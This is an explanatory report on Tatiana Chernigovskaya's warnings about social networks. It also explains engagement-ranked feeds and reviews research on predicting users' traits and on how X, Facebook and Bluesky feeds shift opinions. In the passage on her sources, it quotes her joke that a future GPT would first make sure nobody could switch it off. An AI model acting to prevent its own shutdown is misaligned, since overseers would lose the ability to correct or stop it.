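# Tatiana Chernigovskaya on algorithms, social networks and the manipulation of human choices

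## Who Chernigovskaya is and how recommendation systems work

Tatiana Vladimirovna Chernigovskaya is a Russian neurolinguist who studies how the brain handles language. She directs the Institute for Cognitive Studies at St Petersburg University and lectures widely to the public. Since the late 2010s she has warned that digital platforms can predict and steer people, and that people are becoming easier to manipulate. These warnings concern software and mass behaviour, which are outside her training.

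### Training and research

Chernigovskaya took her first degree in English philology and specialised in experimental phonetics, the laboratory study of speech sounds, according to her St Petersburg University CV, *Черниговская Татьяна Владимировна*. She then moved into physiology and worked at the Sechenov Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences from 1972 to 1998, in its laboratories on bioacoustics, differences between the brain's hemispheres, and the comparative physiology of the senses. Her first dissertation, in 1977, dealt with how people hear slow fluctuations in loudness, and with the same fluctuations in speech.

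Sources differ slightly on her doctoral degrees. Kazan Federal University's *Tatyana Vladimirovna Chernigovskaya will be the key speaker of the Summit* (2024) lists two doctorates, one in philology and one in biology. Her St Petersburg State University curriculum vitae records a single doctoral dissertation, on the evolution of linguistic and cognitive functions, which she defended in 1993 in two specialities, the theory of language and physiology.

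Chernigovskaya has been a professor at St Petersburg University since 1995. St Petersburg University's *Chernigovskaya Tatiana* lists her publications up to 2017, including papers from the 1980s on bilingualism and the two hemispheres, brain-imaging studies of how Russian speakers form verbs, and eye-tracking studies of how people read ambiguous sentences. In *More on Brain and Semiosis* (2021), she turned to the philosophy of consciousness. She said in St Petersburg University's *When a person relies on AI to solve complex cognitive problems* (2025) that her current research covers how consciousness relates to language and the brain, as well as memory, reading, decision-making and the brains of simultaneous interpreters. She added that nothing she had done in science amounted to a discovery.

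This record makes her an authority on what happens when a reader settles on one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, but it gives her no comparable authority on how changing a feed affects a million users. Her publication list contains nothing on platforms or feeds, and she does not run experiments on them. Her closest publication to the subject is probably a 2009 conference paper on the semiotics of free will. She is not an outsider to the technology, since her research interests include artificial intelligence and she has sat since 2019 on the bureau of a Russian Academy of Sciences council on the methodology of AI and cognitive research. But when she talks about social networks, she mostly draws on other people's findings, and the strength of her claims depends on those findings.

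Her public standing rests on her work popularising science, for which the Russian Academy of Sciences gave her its gold medal for 2017. She received the OGANESSON Prize in 2025, partly for the same work. She has presented television programmes and speaks to general audiences around the country. St Petersburg University's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya during a lecture on AI in Kazan* (2024) reports one such talk, on the brain, which she and the Moscow scientist Alexander Kaplan gave at a technology park.

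### How a feed decides what to show

A recommendation system is software that uses data on past behaviour to choose and order what each user sees. The older arrangement, the chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Twitter worked more or less that way until 2016. Order matters because people rarely reach the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 per cent of the posts in theirs.

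Most large platforms now use engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to click, like, reply or keep watching. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that engagement stands in for larger goals a company may have, such as advertising revenue or keeping its users content for years. Those goals don't help software pick the next post for one person at one moment, but engagement does, because the software can record immediately whether the user reacted to a post or scrolled past it. Engagement is also commercially convenient, since session length, engagement and return visits all measure attention that companies can sell to advertisers, according to another essay from the institute.

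The process starts with digital traces, the records people leave when they use online services, such as likes, searches, purchases and viewing time. Traces from millions of people form part of big data, the term for very large collections of records. According to the documentation that X (2026), formerly Twitter, published with the code of its "For You" feed, the system fetches the user's recent history of likes, replies and shares. It then collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from a search across the whole platform for posts that match that history. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

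For each post that remains, a model estimates the probability of fifteen separate reactions. They include liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that sets how much that reaction counts, and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × probability of each reaction)

The system adjusts this figure, for instance to keep one author from filling the feed, and then shows the highest-ranked posts first.

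An invented example with only two reactions makes the arithmetic plain. Let a like weigh 1 and a reply weigh 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 | 0.20 |
| B | 4% | 5% | 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 | 0.54 |

The user is more than twice as likely to like post A, but post B comes first because of the weights. If a reply weighed less than 1.5, post A would lead. X also gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. If a report weighs minus 100 and post B has a 0.5 per cent chance of drawing one, B's score falls by 0.50 to 0.04, below A's.

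Real recommendation systems can use ratios higher than ten to one. When Twitter first released its weights in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, as New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?* That made one reply worth 54 likes. A reply that the tweet's author answered was worth 75 retweets.

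Finally, the system adds the user's response to the history it uses for its next predictions. If the user replies to post B, the estimated chance of a reply to a similar post might rise from 5 to 8 per cent, which would lift that post's score from 0.54 to 0.84. The user then sees more such posts and has more chances to reply, and the cycle repeats. The formula doesn't account for why the person replied, so an insult and a thank-you note count the same. This may be one reason why users in the study *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them.

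How much a higher score enlarges a post's audience is less certain. The simulation in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which rebuilds an X-style ranker with four reactions, makes exposure proportional to score, up to a ceiling of 50,000 views. Under that rule, post B would reach 2.7 times as many people as post A. This is a reasonable simplification for a model, but real platforms are more complicated. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), Narayanan discusses a rule that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. He warns against assuming that this multiplied their reach by the same amount, because reach depends on how users respond at every turn of the loop.

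Outsiders can therefore know the design of such a system quite well and still be unable to explain a particular feed. The weights change often. Twitter had already revised its 2023 figures once by the time Narayanan wrote. When X published new code in January 2026, the release did not appear to include the weights, according to *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI. Other platforms also use different measures. YouTube ranks mainly by expected watch time, and TikTok seems to give considerable weight to whether people watch a video to the end.

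### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is open influence that works by giving a person reasons or information. Manipulation is influence, usually hidden, that works by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting its weak points. A doctor who posts the results of a vaccine trial and urges readers to get vaccinated is clearly persuading them. A swindler who advertises useless pills at the hours when frightened patients lie awake is clearly manipulating them.

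A feed fits neither description well, because ranking software makes no argument. If a woman sees ten true reports of burglaries in one week and buys an alarm, each report has informed her openly and accurately. But the system chose those ten because she had lingered on burglaries before, and it never showed her how rare they are in her town. Each report looks like persuasion when taken alone, but the selection as a whole relies on a familiar weakness, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

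One rough test of the influence is whether she would still want the alarm if somebody explained the selection to her. The test helps but doesn't settle much, because many people know that software ranks their feed and still seem to be influenced by it.

The choice of signals probably matters more. People decide to reply to a post, but they often pause over one without meaning to. Narayanan was glad to find that Twitter's 2023 formula apparently ignored pauses, since ranking by them would promote trashy material that people "can't help rubbernecking". The list of predicted reactions that X published in 2026 includes these pauses as "dwell". A feed that rewards involuntary attention is closer to manipulation than one that rewards deliberate replies, but without the weights, nobody outside the company can tell how much closer X has moved. The list also includes "not interested", a button that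 lets users openly correct the system, which is a reason to consider the feed less manipulative.

A company can profit from users' anxiety without any engineer wanting them to be anxious, because giving replies a large weight in the ranking is enough. The definition of manipulation given above does not require intent, so it covers this case, though people who think manipulation needs a manipulator would not use the word here. Even on their stricter view, a company's position changes once it can see what its formula promotes. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by clicks, and misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. The company then switched to watch time. If it had seen the result and kept ranking by clicks, the defence that nobody intended it would have been much weaker.

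### Fakes, and what counts as her word

Fraudsters have used Chernigovskaya's own face and voice to manipulate people. On 30 October 2026 the Russian technology site CNews reported in *Цифровая подмена* (2026) that fake videos of her were circulating. The university warned that fraudsters were using AI to make deepfakes, video or audio that imitates a real person. They ran social media pages in her name, advertised dubious goods and sold online courses she had no connection with. PITER TV's *Татьяна Черниговская предупредила о мошенниках, использующих её образ и голос* has the fullest account of the warning.

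The university said that Chernigovskaya has no personal pages or blogs on social networks, so any account that writes to people in her name, gives advice or offers paid services is false. It named its own website as the only place for verified information about her work. Specialists quoted alongside the warning suggested looking for unnatural facial movements, lips out of step with the sound, and visual flaws, but a good fake may show none of these. The statement about accounts is more useful because anyone can apply it without special skill. In *МВД* (2026), a report from 23 November, Парламентская газета wrote that the Russian interior ministry had warned of fraudsters posing as other well-known people through fake accounts and deepfakes.

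AI had produced convincing text about her before this episode. In her March 2025 St Petersburg University interview, she said that the rector of a Moscow university had asked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, who Chernigovskaya was. Within minutes it produced a detailed analysis of her career, which she at first thought a person had written.

A video clip or an aphorism printed over her photograph is poor evidence of what she thinks, even if it sounds like her. Some of the clips are surely genuine recordings that other people have reposted, but viewers can't easily check this without a date and a venue. This report draws her views only from dated interviews and from reports of her lectures.

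These sources vary in how directly they report her words. The 2025 interview, published on her own university's site, gives her answers at length. The account of the Kazan lecture is less direct, because it is the university's English digest of an article in the newspaper Business Online. In it she says that if she were a future version of GPT, she would first make sure nobody could switch her off. St Petersburg University kept her introduction to the remark, in which she called it a stupid joke. A shorter digest could easily have left that out and made the joke read as a forecast.

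## What she says platforms do to people

Chernigovskaya warns that platforms can use data on behaviour to predict what people will do, that they use this to steer choices and opinions, and that people are becoming easier to manipulate. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a bookshop may correctly predict that a customer will buy the next crime novel without influencing his tastes.

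Chernigovskaya's documented words are less direct than that summary. No dated interview or lecture report has turned up in which she states any of the three claims outright or discusses recommendation systems. She may well have done so, because she speaks often and news reports include only a few sentences of a long lecture. In her statements from 2017 to 2026, most of which concern AI or the internet in general, she worries about exposure, opaque software, fakes and weakening minds. A case for the three claims has to draw on these worries and include some reasoning that is not hers.

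### Prediction

She came closest to the first claim in November 2017, at a round table on contemporary art during the St Petersburg International Cultural Forum. She said the world had become transparent and everybody knew everything about everybody, down to what they had eaten the day before and what wine they had bought. According to St Petersburg University's *We have played enough in the digital world* (2017), she concluded that the genome was now a person's most secret information, but that even this could leak, because people would do the sequencing and store the result in somebody's database.

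In these remarks she describes exposure, which provides data for prediction but isn't enough on its own. A receipt shows that a man bought wine yesterday. To predict that he will buy it again on Friday, a shop needs a series of purchases, by him or by customers like him, and a model that finds the pattern. "Everybody" is also too broad. The shop knows about the wine but the neighbours usually don't, so only those who hold the records can make the prediction.

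In her March 2025 interview with St Petersburg University, Chernigovskaya said that a career profile DeepSeek had written of her showed that neural networks can analyse information as well as collect it. She said she would have found it hard to write anything so detailed about a colleague, and that the experience made her "very wary". Software that can turn scattered records into a coherent account of a person is closer to what a platform would need to predict behaviour than software that only collects the records. But the profile covered a public figure's past, and in her account nobody asked DeepSeek to predict what she would do next.

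She firmly rejects mind-reading scanners as a route to prediction. When the news agency RIA Novosti asked her in September 2024 when portable ones would arrive, she answered, "They will not." In the English text of that interview, St Petersburg University's *RIA Novosti* (2024), she explains that she might be able to tell from a brain image that someone was very likely listening to music, but not whether it was Mozart or the metal band Rammstein. She would never say that the person was thinking about something in particular.

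If she is right, platforms must base any predictions on behaviour. This is an inference from her answer, which she doesn't draw herself. It makes the first claim easier to defend, because a ranking system can work from behaviour without access to anyone's thoughts. Her institute tracks participants' eye movements, which she told RIA Novosti show where their focus goes and what information interests them. A feed that records how long a user pauses over a post collects a much cruder version of the same signal from far more people.

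Elsewhere in the interview, talking about experiments on animal consciousness, she said that behaviour can have different causes and that scientists might find a hundred explanations for the same data. The same caution applies to people online. A woman who lingers on a report of a plane crash may be afraid of flying, know somebody on board, or have put the phone down to answer the door.

A platform can often predict how people will react without an explanation for it, since its ranking formula doesn't consider their reasons. According to the news agency NIA Nizhny Novgorod, Chernigovskaya made a similar point about AI in general in August 2026, when she said that it has no real picture of the world but can behave as if it had one because it is well trained. Applied to feeds, her remark suggests that prediction without understanding will work while people keep to their habits and fail when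 the hidden cause changes. For example, a woman who reacted to a crash report because she knew somebody on board may never want to see another one.

### Steering

Her closest example of software that steers a person comes from chess. She gave it in a talk at a Russian Academy of Education conference during Russia's Year of Science and Technology, 2021, where she described people as surrounded by multiplying "digital monsters". AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. She said it could start from nothing and, after playing a million games in 24 hours, beat any person or program.

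She found a kind of artificial intuition more dangerous. St Petersburg University's *‘Preserving humanity in a digital world’* reports her saying that AlphaZero leads its opponent into zugzwang, a position in which every available move makes things worse. The player believes he has caught the program, makes several more moves and finds himself trapped. She compared this to a "cognitive attack" and said that digital things "can outplay us if we don't wake up".

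The chess example illustrates steering vividly, because the player chooses every move himself, for reasons that seem good at the time. Somebody who follows one recommended video after another could be in a similar position. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and needs no information about its opponent. The example therefore supports the idea that software can outmanoeuvre people without knowing anything about them, but gives little support to the claim that platforms use people's data to steer them. Chess also has a clear loser, while whether a user has lost anything after an evening of videos depends on what she wanted from the evening.

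In 2024 Chernigovskaya spoke about software that its makers don't understand. In a lecture in Kazan that April, she said humanity had never before faced "a real competitor". She mentioned the Luddites, who fought against machines, but thought the present situation was different because the new systems teach themselves. St Petersburg University quoted her as saying that more and more experts admit they are not sure what goes on inside these systems. She repeated the point to RIA Novosti in September, adding that creators sometimes don't know what logic their programs follow. Her example was the 2016 match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo made a move that no one had made before, and experts could not work out where it had come from.

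This complicates the second claim, because engineers who can't tell why a model favours certain posts will find it hard to use that model to push a chosen opinion, and equally hard to promise that it pushes none. Even if a company published its feed's secret weights, nobody would gain the understanding that Chernigovskaya says is missing.

Her own field offers a better argument that people can be steered than the game programs do. In an undated lecture on the future of books, reported on St Petersburg University's Chinese-language site, she said that experience keeps building the brain's networks after birth, so what a child sees and hears matters enormously. In an undated conversation with the novelist Eugene Vodolazkin, she described human beings as creatures that create worlds and live in them. She said in St Petersburg University's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya* that nobody yet knows whether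 the material world or the created one influences us more, and asked why else people would cry over books.

She took this furthest on 24 August 2026, in a lecture called "Cognition: who or what?" at a cognitive science conference in Nizhny Novgorod. She asked whether people can trust their brains not to lie to them, and answered that they can't be sure the world they perceive is the only possible one, because the brain helps construct it. To a person who is hallucinating, she said, the hallucinated world is as reliable as the world others take to be real. The fullest account of the lecture is NIA Nizhny Novgorod's *«Нам бы надо опомниться»* ("We ought to come to our senses", 2026).

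If people live in a world that their brains construct, and experience supplies much of the material, then anyone who selects a large part of their experience gains some influence over that world. A platform makes such a selection when it orders what people see for hours a day. The inference about influence and its application to platforms are not Chernigovskaya's, since in these talks she was speaking about books, music, upbringing and perception.

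The argument is plausible, but it applies equally to schools, newspapers and relatives. It doesn't show that a feed has more influence than these, or how much influence a feed has. Someone could accept everything Chernigovskaya says about the brain and still expect that changing a feed's rankings for a month would leave most people's opinions unchanged.

### Strangers and fakes

She is much more specific about people who deceive others online. She told RIA Novosti that nobody on social media or in a computer game can be sure who the other person is. In her example, a child thinks he is talking to Petia or Ivan, who is 12 like him, when it may be Sidor Petrovich, who is 72 and runs a drug gang. She also said that "it is possible to make a fake of any kind" with today's technology. She imagined a child watching a fake scene in which he walks and talks and his parents appear, and warned that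 a child deceived this way risks disappearing.

Two years later, fraudsters were using fake videos of Chernigovskaya herself, CNews reported. These cases are plainly manipulation, but they don't show that a platform steers anyone. A person does the manipulating, using the disguise and audience that the platform provides. Someone like Sidor Petrovich could do the same on a network with a strictly chronological feed.

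She also grants that remote contact does good. Social media are important, she said in the same interview, for a sick or lonely person who doesn't work or leave home and has nobody to talk to except a cat. Many people kept up their social lives online during the COVID-19 lockdowns. She praised some computer games too, saying they are educational and train speed of thought and reaction.

The benefit she concedes and the danger both arise because strangers can reach people online. A housebound man can find company this way, but he has fewer ways than most people to check who the strangers are. Her examples therefore suggest that the people who gain most from online company may also be among the easiest to deceive, though she does not say this herself. They don't support a general verdict that social media harm their users.

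### Whether people are becoming easier to manipulate

Manipulation could become easier because the tools improve or because people's defences weaken, and Chernigovskaya explicitly addresses the tools. In Nizhny Novgorod she said that humanity had entered an age in which it is getting harder to tell a fake from reliable information, and that doing so takes serious expertise. Her example was that AI can already draft legal opinions but may cite sources that don't exist. According to NIA Nizhny Novgorod, she said that somebody must then spend time and money checking them.

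She had used a more striking case at Moscow University's Lomonosov Readings, an annual conference. According to St Petersburg University's Chinese-language site, she cited a picture made by the image generator DALL-E 2 that had won a prize at the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards. She offered it as proof that AI can make art as good as people's. It also suggests that trained judges are not reliably better than anyone else at spotting a synthetic image. The same judges would have had an easier job ten years earlier, so none of this requires people to have changed.

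The idea that defences are weakening rests largely on her distinction between information and knowledge. She told RIA Novosti that information is whatever a person can find on the internet, while knowledge is structured, connecting causes with effects to form a picture of the world. In her view, acquiring knowledge takes a teacher who can explain what the information means. For example, a person can read online that the Earth is round or that it is flat and rests on a turtle. Both claims are information, but it takes knowledge to explain why people stopped believing the second.

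This makes a reasonable theory of manipulation, though she did not present it as one. A reader with no picture of the world has to judge each item by how confident, familiar or popular it looks, and other people can fake all of those. In her lecture on books she called education a key, and said that a person without it cannot read the information that an educated person draws from the same surroundings. This explains why some people are easier to fool than others. To show that their number is growing, she would need evidence that fewer people are now educated, and school and university attendance might well be evidence of the opposite.

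She expects a decline because people are getting used to handing mental work to machines. In the 2025 interview she said she had recently read several articles in reputable international journals suggesting that people who entrust complex tasks to AI can lose creative ability. She named none of them and acknowledged that there was little large-scale research so far. At the Lomonosov Readings she said more broadly that AI development might cause natural intelligence to degrade. Even if the articles are right, creativity and resistance to manipulation are different abilities, and many creative people have been deceived.

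In Nizhny Novgorod, she retold an observation by Alexander Auzan, dean of economics at Moscow State University. Strong students can prepare a presentation of 72 slides, but when somebody asks about a contradiction between slides eight and ten, they no longer remember what was on them. She connected this with memory that "lies in the pocket", in a phone, and asked why anyone should remember the multiplication table when a device does the sums.

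In the same lecture she said that she knew people with perfect memories who were not at all clever, and that understanding means compressing a text to its main point. So she was not simply asking people to store more facts. The slides are a problem because nobody can notice a contradiction without holding both statements in mind at once. A voter who has forgotten Monday's promise won't notice when Thursday's contradicts it. She did not apply the point to politics herself, but this is probably the best link between her worry about memory and the claim about manipulation.

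The story is weak evidence, though, because it is a dean's impression, retold by a colleague, with no earlier class for comparison. Students in 1990 may have forgotten what they wrote on page eight of a long paper too. A phone can also help the voter be sceptical, since she can look up Monday's promise in seconds if she thinks to check.

Chernigovskaya sets a higher standard for research. She told RIA Novosti that her institute expects experimental results and does not accept a thesis that is only philosophical talk. She also praised longitudinal studies, which follow the same people for years, as a way to learn how attitudes to AI change. The third claim needs a study of that kind, with the same test of susceptibility at each stage, but she cites none.

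Some of her other remarks describe people who have lost their bearings. In 2017 she spoke of a "Google" generation of children for whom the border between the real and the virtual is blurred. She told Vodolazkin that modern man is *Homo confusus*, who does not know the basic reference points of the world. In 2024 she said that some adults have little experience dealing with people face to face, and she recalled a post about a 12-year-old girl who attacked a classmate with a knife and then said calmly that killing was different in computer games. She doesn't say in these passages that people without bearings are easier to lead, though they may be. By her own distinction, one shocking post is also information rather than knowledge.

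She has also changed her account of how much choice people have. In 2017 she said that we are always glued to our gadgets and "we can do nothing about it". By 2025 she was saying that if she lost the ability to think because she had delegated thinking to AI, "it will be my own fault". The later view is harder to reconcile with the idea that people are manipulated, since a person who knowingly hands over her thinking to save effort has not had her judgement bypassed, though she may be easier to manipulate afterwards.

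## Whether platforms can predict and steer people

Researchers have tested fairly directly whether platforms can predict and steer people. There is much less evidence on whether people are becoming easier to manipulate, which is a question about change over many years.

### Traits from likes

The best-known evidence for prediction comes from Facebook likes. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the likes of more than 58,000 volunteers, who also supplied demographic profiles and psychological test results. The researchers condensed the likes into a smaller set of patterns, then used regression to predict each trait from those patterns. Their model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent of cases, gay from straight men in 88 per cent, and Black from white Americans in 95 per cent.

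These percentages refer to pairs of users. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85 per cent of the time. Finding everyone in a large group who has a trait is harder, especially if the trait is rare. If 50 users in 1,000 have it, a model that recognises 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 20 per cent of everybody else will flag 40 people who have the trait and 190 who don't. It is therefore wrong about roughly five in six of the people it flags. An advertiser might still find the model useful, since 17 per cent of the flagged group have the trait, compared with 5 per cent of all users.

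Predictions of personality and income are usually only modestly accurate. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, in which digital traces predicted five broad personality traits with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the prediction accounts for, which for income is at most about 18 per cent.

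### Why one person's future is harder

The sceptical case about prediction rests largely on a contest to predict outcomes in the lives of children and their families. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables for each family and covered the child's first nine years. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. They could train their models on the real outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

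A score of 0 meant that a model did no better than guessing the average, and 1 meant a perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

This failure is close to the Facebook successes, since a score of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45, slightly better than the one for income. Matz and colleagues concluded that income was predictable, while Salganik and colleagues concluded that their best predictions were not very accurate. Both conclusions are fair, because a company can profitably sort a million customers with that level of accuracy, but a social worker who relied on it to decide about one child would often be wrong.

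Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions missed. They divided the error into two parts:

expected squared error = spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data + error in estimating that group's average

A better algorithm can improve the estimate of the average, but it can't reduce how much individuals vary around that average. One boy, whom the researchers call Charles, attended school online and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term for which his grades were predicted, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. He moved to the basement years after the data for the prediction ended, so no algorithm could have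 used that fact.

Guessing a trait is easier than predicting a choice because a trait such as party loyalty has usually left traces for years, while a choice also depends on what happens after the prediction. For example, a man's likes may show that he is probably a Democrat, but he could still miss the vote because his car breaks down on polling day.

A feed avoids much of this difficulty because it only predicts what a user will do in the next few seconds. The contest therefore doesn't show that feeds predict badly. But a feed can also succeed without foreseeing anyone's choice, because it only needs to rank posts correctly. If the software estimates that a post has a 5 per cent chance of drawing a reply, the user probably won't reply, but the post still ranks first if the others have an even lower chance.

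Newer work uses "digital twins", language models that are given information about a person and then answer questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins that predicted people's answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy. People asked the same questions twice give the same answers only about 82 per cent of the time, so the twins came fairly close to the practical limit.

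Much of that accuracy may come from knowing what people in general are like. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that giving a model a detailed personal record, instead of demographic facts alone, made its predictions about individuals only slightly more accurate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) warns that a model that has learned nothing about any individual can still make small errors on average by guessing a typical personality for everyone, because most people are fairly typical. Many of the models in that study stayed close to such guesses. GPT-4 did best, and since it dates from 2023, newer models may well do better.

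### What X's feed did to political opinions

The most direct evidence that a platform's own feed can steer opinion comes from an experiment on X that the economist Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and three co-authors ran in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they paid American users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching it on and of switching it off.

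Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one ended up more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. About 25 per cent of those who moved considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20 per cent of those who stayed. Those who moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55 per cent of it. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not change.

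Seven weeks without the algorithmic feed changed none of these attitudes among people who had started on it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. The algorithmic feed showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists than the chronological feed did. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feed too.

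T-invariant's *Social Networks*, an interview with Zhuravskaya, describes the shift in opinion as irreversible, which is too strong. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The people who had it switched off were a different group, who had been using it before the study began. Zhuravskaya also says that the experiment was not designed to measure very long-term effects.

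The two groups may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that something like a desire for control could explain part of the asymmetry.

The experiment supports the claim that a feed can change opinions, but not that anyone at X intended to change them. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that her team could not tell whether the owner had intervened deliberately or the algorithm was promoting whatever holds attention. The tilt to the right began before the current owner, Elon Musk, bought the platform. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), based on an experiment that kept nearly two million accounts on a chronological feed, found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the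 mainstream left in six of seven countries.

Democrats' opinions hardly moved in the 2023 experiment, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. "You can mostly persuade those who are in doubt," Zhuravskaya said.

### Why Facebook and Instagram looked different

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to move consenting users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and they spent 21 per cent less time on Facebook, according to Dean Eckles (2023) in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*. But their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

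Much of the apparent conflict with the X result arises because Guess and colleagues only switched the ranked feed off, and switching it off changed no attitudes on X either. If a ranked feed works by changing whom people follow, it could have shaped Facebook users' opinions for years, and a three-month break would not reveal that. But their result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Facebook's ranking never had much effect on opinions. Switching the ranking on for people who had never used it would help to decide between these explanations, but the Meta experiment didn't include such a group.

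Results also depend on which outcomes researchers measure. X's algorithm changed opinions about fairly new subjects, such as the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine. Both teams also measured hostility between the parties, which is probably harder to change in a few weeks, and neither found an effect.

Facebook also altered its ranking during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy news fell by about 24 per cent as a share of news views. The comparison group therefore saw less untrustworthy news than usual for part of the study. This seriously weakens conclusions about what Facebook normally shows people, but it is not evidence that the normal feed would have changed their attitudes.

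Gauthier and colleagues say the effects they found on X are also specific to that platform and time. In 2023, X had a new owner and a very political audience.

The Facebook and Instagram result is better evidence against large effects than against tiny ones. Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, had predicted effects on attitudes of 0.02 standard deviations or less. The margins of error were too wide to detect most effects that small. A change as large as the 0.12 found on X would probably have been detectable.

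### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's algorithmic feed and changed only people's exposure to hostile political posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed a ten-day study with a browser extension installed. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. For the last seven days, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

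Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimated that these changes were equal in size to three years or more of the usual rise in hostility between American parties. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

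About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Hidden influence that works partly through anger comes close to manipulation. But because researchers exerted the influence here, the study shows what a platform could do rather than what X was doing.

A longer trial found smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Most of the rankings promoted constructive posts, and one added news from credible outlets. Together they narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees, and lowered an overall index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The extension that reordered the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their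 phones.

The team's paper *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the Meta experiments found no effect because they tested different changes from the team's. This is plausible, since a chronological feed removes the ranking without removing hostile posts.

The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary engagement ranking promotes such posts. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Over eight weeks around the 2024 election, an engagement-based feed showed roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the vote, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. People using the engagement-based feed came to see their network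 as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. On X, by contrast, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones.

A sceptic can accept all these results and still think the alarm is overdone. One or two degrees on a 100-degree scale is a small change, and people's feelings seem to change less than their feeds do. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared a week on X's algorithmic feed with a week on its chronological feed and reached a similar conclusion on users' attitudes and beliefs about their information environment.

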